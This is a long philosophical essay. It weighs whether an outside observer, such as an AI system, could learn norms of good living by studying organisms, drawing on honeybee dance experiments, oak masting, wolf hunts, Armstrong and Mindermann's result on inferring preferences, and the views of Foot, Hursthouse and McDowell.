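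In 1975 James Gould published a way to separate the two explanations. Bees that see a bright lamp in the hive treat it as the sun and measure the angle of the dance from it. Gould painted over the dancers' ocelli, three small eyes on top of the head, so that they barely noticed the lamp and kept measuring from the vertical. The other bees did notice it, so they read the dances as pointing to places where the dancers had never been. Many recruits went to those places, and scent on the dancers could hardly have led them there.

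Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, then attached tiny transponders to recruits and tracked them with radar. The bees flew in roughly the direction and for roughly the distance the dance indicated. The team also caught some recruits as they left the hive and released them elsewhere. These bees flew as if they had started from the hive and ended up in the wrong place, so they weren't simply following a scent to the feeder. But recruits often searched near the unscented feeder without finding it. Wenner was right that scent matters, though it seems to matter mostly at the end of the flight.

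Von Frisch was right about what the honeybee dance is for, but for years he was more certain than his evidence justified. He had shown that the dance contains information a human observer can use. To show that bees use it too, someone had to change the information and see whether the bees went somewhere else.

His view that the dance is instinctive has held up less well. It was a natural view to take, since every normal colony dances. *The cognitive side of communication in social insects* (2025) quotes his remark that the brain of a bee is "not made for thinking". In *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance* (2023), Dong, Lin and colleagues tested whether bees learn any of the dance. They set up five colonies containing only a queen and 2,800 one-day-old workers, so that the first bees to dance had no dancers to follow. Five other colonies, taken from the same sources,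 had bees of all ages. The researchers trained foragers from every colony to a feeder 150 metres away and filmed the first dances of five bees per colony, when the bees were about nine or ten days old.

The bees without teachers danced, but their dances were more disordered, their waggle runs varied more in direction, and they signalled too great a distance. Twenty days later, their order and direction had improved, but they still signalled distances that were too long. Bees that could follow experienced dancers had none of these problems to begin with.

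Dong and colleagues admit that age or flying practice might explain the later improvement. The first dances are harder to explain this way, because both groups were about the same age and had foraged at the same distance. Still, a colony without older bees may lack more than the chance to learn dancing from them. Ken Tan, one of the researchers, suggested to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) that learning may help bees adjust to the shape of their own colony's dance floor, or pick up a measure of distance that suits the local landscape.

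The general mistake was to infer that because all bees do the dance, they don't learn it. But all the bees anyone had watched had grown up among dancers.

Researchers are still revising the account of the waggle dance. *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* (Wang, Mach and colleagues, 2025) reports that recruits expect to meet prominent landscape features that the dancer met on her flight. If so, a recruit learns more from the dance than a direction and a distance, and she combines it with her own memory of the area.

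The evidence that a colony needs the dance is also limited. According to *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance*, few studies have tested its value under natural conditions. In one, published in 2002, Gavin Sherman and Kirk Visscher compared colonies whose dances gave the right direction with colonies whose dances they had disoriented. Correct directions sometimes helped a colony collect more food and sometimes made no difference. Foot's claim that a forager needs to dance may still be true over a whole year, but a naturalist who tested it when flowers were plentiful could conclude that the dance made no difference.

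### Acorns and short studies

The same thing can happen with oaks. An oak drops a huge crop of acorns in some autumns and hardly any in others. The heavy years, which ecologists call mast years, come at irregular intervals, and oaks of the same species over a wide area tend to have them together. A naturalist who saw only one poor autumn might decide that these oaks were failing to reproduce, while one who saw only a good autumn might decide that an oak produces thousands of acorns every year and that any tree without them is defective.

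A naturalist needs to observe the oaks over more years. Looking at more trees wouldn't help much, because if the whole forest has a poor year, you learn little more from ten thousand oaks than from fifty. Walter Koenig and his colleagues counted acorns on the same trees in central California every autumn from 1980 to 1991, and only a record of this kind can show that the crop rises and falls.

It also takes a long record to explain why oaks produce very large crops in some years and few acorns in others. One explanation is that squirrels, jays and insects can't eat all of a very large crop, so more acorns survive to sprout. Another is that wind pollinates oaks more efficiently when they all flower heavily at once. On either explanation, an oak without acorns in a poor year is normal, and one that produced the same moderate crop each year would look healthier but might leave fewer seedlings.

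### Which checks would work on people

An outsider could compare people in many settings, since human societies vary far more than wolf packs do and are well documented. But there is no human equivalent of Ellesmere Island. Every human group, including small bands of hunter-gatherers, teaches and enforces customs, so no setting shows how people live without them. Schenkel's experience also suggests that adding more settings isn't enough if they share the same fault. If every society in a sample kept women out of public life, comparing those societies wouldn't reveal what effect this had. An outsider could at least check for the fault of the Basel enclosure by asking whether the people it was studying were free to leave. What prisoners do to each other over rank is evidence about people in prisons, and an outsider should be slow to generalize from it to human life.

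Experiments are harder to do on people. Offering them something and seeing whom they share it with, as Mech did with the hares, is harmless enough if they agree to it, and psychologists and economists often do this. Trying Gould's lamp trick on people would mean deceiving them, and some deceptions are worse than others. It would be monstrous to repeat Dong's experiment by raising children among other children, with no adults to learn from, to see whether they grow up honest. Researchers can study children whom war or neglect has deprived of adults, but these children have usually also gone without food, safety and affection, so it is hard to tell which loss did the damage. The most direct test of how much of morality each generation has to learn from the last is therefore off limits to human scientists too, so an AI system is at no special disadvantage here.

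Following people as they grow up is allowed if they or their parents consent, but it takes decades. An outsider could start from the long-term studies that human researchers have already done. When reading them, it would need to remember that bees have to learn to dance accurately, even though dancing is part of how they live. So the fact that children have to learn to keep promises doesn't show that promise-keeping is only a social norm. Nor does it show that promise-keeping is something more, since children also learn table manners.

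The remaining method is to ask what depends on a trait. For people, this often requires no experiment, since an outsider could study what happened to the many groups in history in which trust broke down. The difficulty is the same as with the fifth wolf. If it joins the hunt, the pack may eat sooner, and if it hangs back, it is less likely to break a rib. A naturalist with a complete record of hunts would know how often each of these things happened, but not whether to judge the wolf by how soon the pack ate or by whether the wolf avoided injury.

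## Choosing the ends that a trait is measured against

Suppose a naturalist watches one wolf through 100 elk hunts. It joins 80 and hangs back from 20. She also notes how many other wolves attack each time. In 56 hunts, fewer than four others attack, so one more wolf could make a difference. In the other 44, there are already enough. The wolf joins 50 of the 56 hunts that are short of wolves and 30 of the 44 that aren't. These numbers are imaginary, but the cut-off of four comes from the Yellowstone research.

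How often does this wolf fail? It depends on what you think it should be doing.

| Standard | What counts as a failure | Failures in 100 hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Help with every hunt | Hanging back | 20 |
| Help whenever help would make a difference | Hanging back from a hunt that is short of wolves | 6 |
| Help when it makes a difference, and otherwise stay safe | Those 6, and also joining a hunt that has enough wolves | 36 |
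| Keep away from hooves | Joining | 80 |
| Do whatever this wolf does | Nothing | 0 |

The wolf's behavior is the same in every row. By the second standard it is a dependable hunter with six lapses, and by the fourth it ought to stay out of danger and usually fails to. Most people would rightly reject the last two rows at once, because they assume that a wolf has to eat and that animals aren't usually bad at living their own lives. Observing another hundred hunts would not supply either assumption.

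### Why more watching doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers write programs to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Much of this work concerns people, but researchers considered animals early on. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons in 2000 for inferring rewards, and one was that reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how humans and animals learn.

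The proof needs three terms. A policy is a complete rule of behaviour, which gives the agent's action in every situation. A reward function assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent is after. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, habits, biases and blunders. If π is the policy we observe, then a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour when

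p(R) = π.

The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is to let the planner ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. So even complete knowledge of how a wolf behaves rules out no reward function. You can attribute any aim to the wolf and describe its abilities so that a wolf with that aim would do exactly what this one did.

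Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the policy perfectly and knows how the environment responds to each action. This observer knows, for example, that a wolf that never eats will die, but not that dying is bad for the wolf.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because the agent's preferences stay the same. Other ambiguities disappear if you can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The new ambiguity remains because the agent may be bad at getting what it wants. If you follow the wolf into bison country, you learn more of its policy, but a planner that ignores its reward function can produce this fuller policy just as easily.

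### Why simplicity doesn't help either

Scientists constantly face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether the simplest pair of planner and reward function would be the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. Applied to the wolf, these are:

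- **The wolf is after nothing.** Every action has a reward of zero, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- **The wolf wants to do exactly what it does.** The action it takes always has a reward of 1 and every other action has 0, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward. This wolf never fails.
- **The wolf wants to avoid exactly what it does.** The action it takes has a reward of −1, and the planner picks the lowest reward available. This wolf fails in all 100 hunts.

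They call such pairs degenerate. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because applying its planner to its reward function produces that behaviour. Degenerate pairs are close to this minimum complexity because each consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code.

A sensible pairing of goal and planner also has an opposite that produces the same behaviour. A wolf's hunting could mean that it wants to catch the elk and hunts fairly well, or that it wants the elk to escape and has a planner that reliably gets it the opposite of what it wants. As a program, the second explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so an observer that preferred simple explanations would have little reason to choose the first. If it chose the second and tried to help, it might drive elk away from hungry wolves.

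Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they have not proved all of this. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could rig a language to make the sensible pair the shortest. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code, but "reasonable" has no settled definition. They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this mostly from human behavior. A full account of human irrationality would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

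The conjecture may be less plausible for wolves, which presumably have fewer biases to describe. But the argument about the reversed wolf doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were as simple as the degenerate ones, its reversed version would be about equally simple.

### An assumption that naturalists share

The theorem isn't specific to humans, so if behaviour alone doesn't reveal people's goals, it doesn't reveal wolves' goals either. Yet naturalists often agree that a wolf is hunting badly. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people likewise often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and weren't learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational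 behaviour.

Foot and Hursthouse aren't asking what a wolf is trying to achieve. No wolf hunts in order to continue its species, and an oak isn't trying to achieve anything. The one-line proof still applies to their view, because the reward function doesn't have to be anything in the wolf's head. It can also represent a standard that the naturalist applies. The theorem then means that a record of behaviour fits every standard, given a suitable account of how well the animal meets it.

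Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem, that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. This doesn't refute Foot, because her natural history includes purposes as well as behaviour, as in "The wolf hunts to get food." But it does mean that the naturalist had to get those purposes from something other than a record of behaviour.

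Later work has defined the problem more precisely and partly solved it by adding assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers the easier case, in which the observer knows how well the agent plans. Even then, the observer can infer the reward function from behaviour only up to a state-dependent potential. Roughly, you could give the wolf a bonus for arriving at the river and take it back when the wolf leaves, and its behaviour wouldn't change. To settle on one reward function, researchers have to add a convention, and economists and computer scientists use different ones.

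*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred reward may also reflect factors the observer didn't record. If nobody recorded the wolf's injured foot, a program might infer that the wolf disliked hunting. The review says that a model can predict behaviour well without justifying claims about what produces it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about the world. The wolf may have hung back from those six hunts because it mistook a tired elk for a dangerous one.

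Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They consider an agent that starts out clumsy and improves, as a young wolf does. If the observer assumes that the agent improves in one of two mathematically defined ways, some methods of inferring its goals come with guarantees. In other cases, they prove that no guarantee is possible. This is the kind of progress one would expect after Armstrong and Mindermann, since the observer can learn something about the agent's goals once someone has made an assumption about how well it plans.

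The theorem weakens the argument about outsiders less than it seems to. Naturalists make their assumptions about wolves without being wolves, and an AI system could presumably make the same assumptions, or learn from veterinary manuals what people who treat animals count as a failing. But the theorem does rule out the idea that naturalists learn animals' ends from observation alone, without assuming anything about those ends beforehand.

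### Hursthouse's list

Foot assumes only that plants and animals have to maintain themselves and reproduce. Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), says much more about what naturalists take for granted. Roy (2017), in *Virtue Ethics for Relational Beings*, traces how she builds up the list of ends from plants to social animals.

We evaluate a plant's parts and operations (processes such as taking up water) by whether they serve two ends, the survival of the individual and the continuation of the species. An oak's roots serve the first end by holding the tree up and the second by keeping it up long enough to drop acorns.

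Unlike a lettuce, which absorbs what reaches it, a hawk has to find and catch a mouse, and many animals court, build nests or feed their young. Hursthouse therefore counts actions as a further aspect to evaluate, starting at "some indeterminate point" between plants and more complex animals. Roy doubts that this changes much, because Foot already counted actions among an animal's operations. He suggests that barnacles and sponges may still belong with the plants.

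For animals that can feel, Hursthouse adds a third end: the freedom from pain and the enjoyment that are characteristic of their kind. She measures an animal against what is characteristic, not by adding up its pleasures and subtracting its pains. A dog that felt no pain at all would be defective, because pain warns a dog that something is damaging it. An animal that suffers while giving birth isn't defective on that account if it suffers no more than is usual for its kind.

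Animals like this have emotions and desires, which are the fourth aspect. An animal with excellent teeth and a sound stomach would still be defective if it didn't want to eat. It would also be defective if it had no fear of its predators, or if it was terrified of its prey.

Social animals have a fourth end, the good functioning of the group, which Hursthouse explains through the other three. A group functions well when it helps its members to survive, to contribute to the continuance of the species, and to have their characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain. The group therefore has no interests of its own. A wolf pack that grew large and fearsome while its members starved wouldn't be functioning well.

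Hursthouse's examples for this end are all actions, emotions and desires. She says she doesn't know enough physiology to be sure that we evaluate any body part by what it does for the group. The wax glands of a worker honeybee seem to be an example. A worker doesn't need wax to feed herself, but the colony builds its comb from it.

| Kind of organism | Ends | Aspects evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Individual survival; continuance of the species | Parts; operations |
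| Animals that can feel | Those two, with characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain | Parts; operations; actions; emotions and desires |
| Social animals | Those three, with the good functioning of the group | The same four |

Settegast explains in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* that Hursthouse doesn't think we should judge a trait by any one end on the list alone. The ends depend on each other in an animal's life, so we have to ask whether a trait allows the animal to realise all of them together. A wolf that avoided every danger but never bred would do well on survival, and one that bred but abandoned its pups would do something for the continuance of its species, but neither would be living as wolves live.

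The list leaves it unclear whether a good trait must promote every end or only avoid damaging any. In *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism*, Hursthouse (2002) restates her test for human character traits using the weaker condition, that a virtue must "conduce to, or at least not be inimical to" the four ends. It seems sensible to read the animal version the same way. A wolf's thick coat, for example, is not a defect just because it does nothing in particular for the pack.

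### One wolf and four ends

The naturalist can use this list to assess one trait of the wolf that joined 80 hunts, its habit of hanging back.

On the 14 occasions when enough wolves were already attacking, the wolf avoids the risk of a crippling kick by staying out. It loses no food, because another wolf wouldn't make a kill more likely, and the pups eat just as well. Any normal life of hunting involves some pain, so the third end hardly matters here unless wolves enjoy the chase, and even then this wolf has had 80 chases. The group functions as before, since none of its members is worse off. None of the four ends therefore gives us a reason to call these 14 absences failures. By the same reasoning, a wolf that occasionally joins a crowded hunt isn't failing either, provided that the extra danger is small.

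The six hunts that were short of wolves are harder to judge. Suppose that by joining such a hunt a wolf raises the chance of a kill from 10 to 15 per cent, and runs a 1 per cent risk of serious injury. Over 100 such hunts, the pack gets about five more elk and the wolf suffers about one serious injury. If we judged only by the wolf's own survival, and others were willing to feed it, hanging back might serve it very well. But the pack has less to eat, and a habit that works only because other wolves lack it is a poor way to realise all four ends in a pack. So the six absences count against the wolf, though six lapses in 56 hunts hardly make it a bad hunter.

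Now suppose the chance of injury were 5 or 10 per cent. A sound wolf would hang back at some level of risk, but the list of ends doesn't specify that level. Requiring the ends to be served together rules out a wolf that never takes a risk and one that attacks with a broken leg, but it leaves a wide range of wolves in between. Hursthouse seems willing to accept this. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Section 4.4.2, “Good Roots and Good Wolves”*, a summary of part of a book by the philosopher John Hare, mentions her concession that it is sometimes indeterminate whether an individual is a good specimen overall. She also allows that a perfectly endowed animal may live badly because of its circumstances.

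The aspects can distinguish kinds of defect that the ends can't. If the wolf missed those six hunts because of a bad hip, the defect is in one of its parts. If it had eaten and still had no strength, something may be wrong with its digestion, which is an operation. It may be terrified of elk, which would be a defect of emotion. Or it may be healthy, hungry and unafraid, and prefer to let others do the work. Only this last case resembles Foot's free-riding wolf. The attendance record is the same in all four cases, so an observer would have to examine the animal as well as count its hunts.

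### Who chose these ends?

The list produces believable verdicts about the wolf, but so might a different list. Even Foot and Hursthouse disagree about what belongs on it. Roy notes that Hursthouse extends Foot's account without explaining why. He defends the extension by arguing that a theory based on the nature of a species should take account of all its needs. If an animal has emotional and social needs as well as a need for food, it would be strange to leave them out. Foot's version is simple, though, and applies to every living thing without modification.

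A dog might eat, breed, raise its pups and live to fifteen, but enjoy none of it. Something is wrong with this dog according to Hursthouse's list. It is hard to say what is wrong using only Foot's two ends, unless joylessness eventually makes a dog careless about food or pups. Most dog owners would surely agree more with Hursthouse. But it is hard to see how anyone could have learned by observing dogs that enjoyment is one of a dog's ends rather than something that helps it survive.

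Copp and Sobel push this much further. They imagine three experts who study animals, each of whom would use a different standard.

An evolutionary biologist would probably reject every item on the list. By her standard, an animal functions well when it does what maximises its expected genetic contribution to future generations, or what would have maximised it in the environment where its ancestors lived. It may do this best by looking after close relatives, even if it dies as a result and the species as a whole doesn't benefit.

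A descriptive naturalist might want to know what a typical parrot is like in its historical range. If some parrots escape and survive in a new country, she may still treat the original population's features as the standard, even if parrots with those features do badly there.

The third expert is a vet who cares about each animal as a doctor cares about a patient. He might disapprove of alarm calls, because calling draws attention to the caller. Hursthouse would presumably approve of them, because they protect the group.

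These standards often agree. All three experts would find something wrong with a wolf that had a dislocated hip. A wolf pack is usually a family, so the evolutionary biologist would mostly agree with Hursthouse that a wolf does well to help feed its pack. But if an unrelated wolf joined, the biologist might think it did well to eat and save its strength, while Hursthouse's list makes no exception for wolves without relatives in the pack.

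The two standards can also disagree sharply. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs another male fathered, which makes their mothers ready to breed again sooner. By the evolutionary biologist's standard, he may be doing very well. By Hursthouse's list, he has harmed the group by killing several of its members, and anyone defending him would have to argue that the pride functions better for it in some other way.

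The second end can also be interpreted in different ways. According to *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species*, benefiting a species could mean helping it survive as a species or promoting the total welfare of its members. The paper defends a third meaning, which considers the members as parts of the species. Suppose that wolves on a small island have eaten nearly all the moose. A pair that raises six pups has done what wolves characteristically do to continue their kind, but may also have helped cause the island's wolves to die out.

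Copp and Sobel suspect that Foot and Hursthouse use their moral views to decide which facts about animals to compare morality with. If several standards for animals are available, and Foot and Hursthouse pick the one most like morality, then the resemblance between animal norms and moral norms is no evidence for their theory. Copp and Sobel allow that the comparison might still clarify what Foot and Hursthouse think, but it couldn't persuade someone who thought differently, because that person could choose another standard and draw another comparison.

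### Three ways to defend the list

One defence is that Hursthouse isn't competing with scientists. Copp and Sobel take her to claim a scientific status for the list, but Settegast reads her as describing how people evaluate plants and animals when they call one a good specimen. In *Human Nature and Aristotelian Virtue Ethics* (2012), Hursthouse also denies that Foot's naturalism tries to derive ethics from biology. On this reading, an evolutionary biologist can say which wolves leave the most descendants without saying which wolves are good ones. Because these are different subjects, the biologist needn't object to Hursthouse's list.

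This defence works fairly well against the evolutionary biologist, who can do her job without using the word "good". It works less well against the vet, who does call animals healthy and unhealthy, and has as good a claim as anybody to know what is wrong with a dog. Besides, if the list describes a practice, one can ask why an outsider should adopt it rather than another.

A second defence is that one standard is more basic than the others. Land observes that an organism can belong to several kinds at once. As a member of a biological kind, its end is to pass on genes, and as a member of a species in Foot's sense, its end is to survive and reproduce in the way its species does. He argues that the second kind has priority, partly because a living thing can benefit from what happens to it and evaluations of natural goodness depend on this capacity.

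This argument has some merit, since a wolf benefits from a meal but not from the spread of its genes after its death. But if benefit to the animal is what matters, the vet's standard looks better than Foot's, because she calls a free-riding wolf defective even though it benefits from its laziness. To keep that verdict, one has to say that the standard comes from what wolves in general need from each other, and then it isn't obvious why the capacity to benefit is a reason to prefer this standard to the vet's.

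Land also doubts that we can know whether a trait contributes to an end in the right way. He borrows an example from Reid Blackman. Deer characteristically escape predators by running, but one deer escapes because its camouflage keeps predators from seeing it. The camouflage helps it survive, but on Foot's account this is a lucky accident and doesn't make it a good deer. Land thinks we lack a well-informed way to tell such accidents from functions. So even observers who agreed on all the ends could disagree about which traits contribute to them in the right way.

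The third defence, which concedes the most, is to adopt an evolutionary account of function. Millum argues in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* that Foot's judgements about living things require one. If he is right, naturalists should use evolutionary biology to determine what traits are for. That would give the standard a scientific basis, and an outsider could learn it from textbooks. But Foot and Hursthouse can't accept this standard, because it has no particular tendency to support justice or kindness. Thompson's alternative, which defines a trait's function as its place in the life of its kind, avoids this problem but leaves open which parts of that life are the ends.

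### Why the species?

Copp and Sobel also ask why the species should set the standard, rather than the genus, the herd or the genotype. Thompson's partial answer is that we need the life form to describe an animal at all, and Settegast collects some further replies.

John Lemos replies to the point about the genus that a chair has to be a good chair to be a good piece of furniture, and a lion can be a good mammal only by being a good lion. So the wider classification doesn't provide a rival standard, because its standard comes from the species. This seems right, but the same reasoning applies to narrower classifications. A good chair has to be a good armchair or a good dining chair, and these have rather different virtues. Perhaps a good wolf has to be a good Arctic wolf or a good forest wolf. Lemos would need another argument for stopping at the species rather than going below it.

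His reply about groups may provide part of one. Human beings form groups because groups do something for them, so the standards for a good member of a group come from what groups are for in human life. The same holds for wolf packs. If a pack attacked every young wolf that tried to leave, a wolf that joined in might be a good member of that pack, but we could criticise the whole pack by asking what packs do for wolves. This works for the herd and the pack, but not for a local population, which is just the animals that live in a place and need not have formed for any purpose. Copp and Sobel's parrots are the difficult case, because after enough generations in the new country, insisting that the old country sets the standard becomes arbitrary.

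Hursthouse replies to those who would judge us as persons instead of as humans. She says that becoming a person is part of how a human being develops, and that the bare idea of a self-conscious being is too thin to tell us what a good one is like. She thinks the idea of a genotype, whose only standard is the copying of genes, is also too thin to capture how we evaluate. She is probably right about how we evaluate, but Copp and Sobel were asking what justifies evaluating in that way, so a report that we do so can't fully satisfy them.

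Biology doesn't settle which ends a trait should be measured against. Kirkham notes that biologists no longer define a species by a set of essential characteristics. According to Moral Apologetics, Hare concludes from this that there is often no determinate answer to whether a wolf that doesn't cooperate is defective, because whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances and how we classify animals depends partly on our interests.

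Hare's conclusion seems too strong for many cases. A wolf that can't digest meat counts as defective under any classification a zoologist would recognise, whatever her interests. The conclusion is more persuasive for a wolf that doesn't cooperate, because whether that is a defect depends on the prey, the size of the pack and the end one has in mind.

### Are animals the easy case?

Hursthouse holds that we can learn how natural evaluation works from the case of animals before we try it on people. Copp and Sobel reply that evaluating animals is more controversial than she thinks, so her account of animals does little to support her account of human beings.

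They are right about some traits. Shallow roots, a dislocated hip and a refusal to eat each harm the individual, its offspring and its group, so the rival standards agree and an observer doesn't need to be precise about ends. The standards disagree when an animal takes on risk or effort that benefits others, for example by giving an alarm call or helping to bring down an elk. Foot and Hursthouse most need traits of this second kind, because they resemble courage, fairness and generosity.

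So naturalists know that some wolves are defective, and an outsider that accepted a few modest assumptions about ends could know it too. Knowing that the free-riding wolf is defective requires the further assumption that the good of the pack counts in judging the wolf. Most people find that assumption natural, perhaps because humans live in groups and feel strongly about those who eat without working.

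## Why a rational animal's norms may not show in its behaviour

The main objection to studying human beings as a naturalist studies wolves is that a rational animal can ask whether it has good reason to act as it is inclined to. Once it can do that, its behaviour may no longer show how it ought to live. Wolves don't ask why the good of the pack should count in judging how they behave, but people often ask such questions about themselves. Some think they owe strangers nothing, others think they owe them a tenth of their income, and sometimes an argument persuades a person to live differently.

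Hursthouse, who supports the comparison with animals, presents a version of this objection herself in *On Virtue Ethics*, the book in which she drew up the list of four ends.

### What people do and what they could do

Hursthouse begins with the variety of human life. As Settegast explains the argument, nature more or less fixes how members of other species achieve their ends, so a naturalist can list what they eat and how they raise their young. Nobody could compile such a list for human beings, apart from a few commonplaces. Wolf pups usually grow up with their parents, but children may grow up with one parent or two, with grandparents, with nurses or at boarding school, and their parents may enjoy anything from gardening to boxing.

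Variety alone wouldn't stop a naturalist from describing human behaviour. An oak's acorn crop changes enormously from year to year, and a good description of oaks includes this. A patient observer could likewise note that people tend to herd animals in dry country and grow rice where it is wet.

The main difficulty is that people can assess what they do and try to change it. Unlike oaks, they can read a description of how they live and decide to live differently because of it. Hursthouse concludes that "there is no knowing what we can do from what we do do" (quoted in Clewell, 2011, *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*). She makes an exception for obvious physical limits, and possibly for psychological ones. An observer can safely infer, for example, that people will always need water.

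An observer who toured the world in 1700 would have found people holding slaves in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, and could have read about slavery in records thousands of years old. "Human beings keep slaves" would have seemed as secure as many entries in a field guide. Over the next three centuries one country after another abolished slavery, partly because some people had argued that nothing could justify it. The observer's notes would have been accurate, but they couldn't have shown that human beings were able to live without slavery, let alone that they should.

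"Can" and "should" need separate steps, so the argument is easier to assess when set out in full:

1. Human beings live in many different ways.
2. They can assess any of these ways and at least try to change it.
3. So what they do doesn't show the limits of what they can do.
4. When they assess a way of living, they ask whether there is good reason for it, and they can get the answer wrong or fail to act on it.
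5. So what they do doesn't show what they should do either.

The fourth step is essential because if people always judged correctly and acted on their judgement, a record of their behaviour would show how they should live, no matter how often that behaviour changed.

### A way that people can rightly see as good

Hursthouse still says that human beings have a characteristic way of living, which she calls "a rational way". By this she means "any way that we can rightly see as good", that is, any way of living that there is good reason to choose. Her claim has the same grammatical form as "The wolf hunts in packs", but it doesn't name any particular activity. It could be true of both a monk and a trawlerman, provided that each can rightly see his way of living as good.

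Without the word "rightly", any way of living that people saw as good would count as characteristically human, and an observer could find out which ways those were by asking. A slave-owner who was pleased with his life would have met that standard. The word rules him out because he was wrong about what he had reason to do. A whole society can be wrong in this way, and very few people may ever have lived as the definition requires.

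A naturalist can discover a norm even if few individuals meet it. Almost no egg of Thompson's umbrella jelly becomes an adult, but his naturalist can still describe the adult form because she can see which eggs have reached it. To tell which people have judged rightly, she would have to assess their reasons, because their conduct alone doesn't show it.

Foot discusses a case of this kind in *Rationality and Goodness*, an essay in *Moral Philosophy*, edited by Anthony O'Hear. A farm boy from the Sudetenland chose to be hanged rather than join the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. He wrote that he knew what the SS had to do. Joining would have saved his life and probably brought him many rewards, and Foot asks whether refusing was rational. A survey of young men in his position would presumably have shown that he was unusual, but not whether his judgement had failed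 or theirs had.

People can also do the same thing for different reasons. Copp and Sobel point out that a virtue, as Hursthouse understands it, is more than a tendency to act in certain ways. An honest person tells the truth for the right reasons and notices when honesty is at issue. One shopkeeper may always give the correct change because the money belongs to the customer, and another because he is afraid of losing trade. An observer couldn't tell them apart by the change they gave.

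Watching the second shopkeeper for longer may do less to expose him than one would expect, even though he would presumably cheat if he were sure of getting away with it. Copp and Sobel mention psychological research that casts doubt on whether many people have traits like honesty at all. They quote the anthropologist Ruth Benedict, who wrote in 1934 that a child's honesty in one experiment gave almost no indication of whether the child would cheat in another. She concluded that there were honest situations but not honest persons. Other scholars reject such conclusions. But if Benedict was right, an observer of conduct would find no trait of honesty to record, and Hursthouse could still say that people ought to acquire it if they could.

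Hursthouse goes further and says that we don't discover our beliefs about how human life goes by "observation or statistical analysis". This seems too strong. One reason she gives for honesty is that lying doesn't benefit the liar, because other people eventually find out. An opponent who sees no point in honesty might reply that anyone with a little talent can fool most people most of the time. Researchers could at least partly settle this by counting how often liars get caught. She and her opponent also disagree about whether true friendship exists, but counting would help much less there, because researchers would first have to decide what counts as true friendship.

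### The wolf that asks why

The philosopher John McDowell makes a related objection to Foot with a story about a wolf. He published it in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), six years before Foot's *Natural Goodness*, but Hendley notes in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* (2009) that the view McDowell was attacking is basically the one Foot went on to develop.

Suppose that a wolf acquires reason. Until now it has joined the hunt because that is what wolves do. Now it can think of alternatives, such as idling while the others hunt and then taking a share of the meat, and act on them. It asks why it should do its part. Someone might answer, following Foot, that wolves need to hunt together. The wolf could agree and still ask why that gives it a reason to hunt.

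The argument that somebody is offering the wolf goes like this:

1. Wolves need to hunt together.
2. This animal is a wolf.
3. So this wolf has reason to join the hunt.

The conclusion doesn't follow, partly because the first line, that wolves need one another's help, isn't about every individual wolf. It can be true even though this particular wolf eats very well without helping the others. Similarly, you can't work out how many teeth you have from the sentence about 32 teeth. McDowell calls this the "logical impotence" of Aristotelian categoricals.

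Thompson's rule avoids that problem because it was designed to take us from a description of the kind to a judgement about an individual. But the judgement is that the wolf is defective if it doesn't hunt. The wolf can accept this too, and ask why it should mind being defective. To conclude that it has reason to change, we must also assume that being a good specimen of its kind gives the wolf a reason to act. An ordinary wolf never questions this assumption, so a naturalist never has to defend it.

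The wolf might think the matter over and still decide to hunt, perhaps because it cares about the others or thinks it unfair to live off their work, and McDowell isn't arguing against that. But it would then be hunting for those reasons, and what wolves in general need would not settle the matter for it. In a passage that Clewell quotes, McDowell says that reason enables an agent to "step back from anything that might be a candidate" to justify what reason seems to require. The way of life of the agent's own species is one such candidate.

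Suppose every wolf in the region acquires reason. One pack thinks about hunting and carries on as before. In another pack, half the wolves give up hunting, and a third pack takes up fishing. A naturalist who came back after ten years could accurately record what the wolves had decided, but she couldn't assume that the old pattern was still the standard for them, or that any of the new ones was.

An outsider who only wants to know what the norm is might ignore the wolf's question about why anyone should obey it. This works well enough when the norm concerns hunting. It works less well for human beings if their norms are about how to reason, because anyone who knows those norms knows what people have reason to do. The argument about the wolf failed to establish that kind of conclusion.

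Clewell argues that people can do without something that first appeared to be a human need if they find another way to live. Foot had included a larynx capable of speech among the things human beings need. Clewell imagines someone who cannot speak, who joins a community of people with the same condition and finds meaningful work helping others to accept it. Such a person might live very well and not want to change places with anyone.

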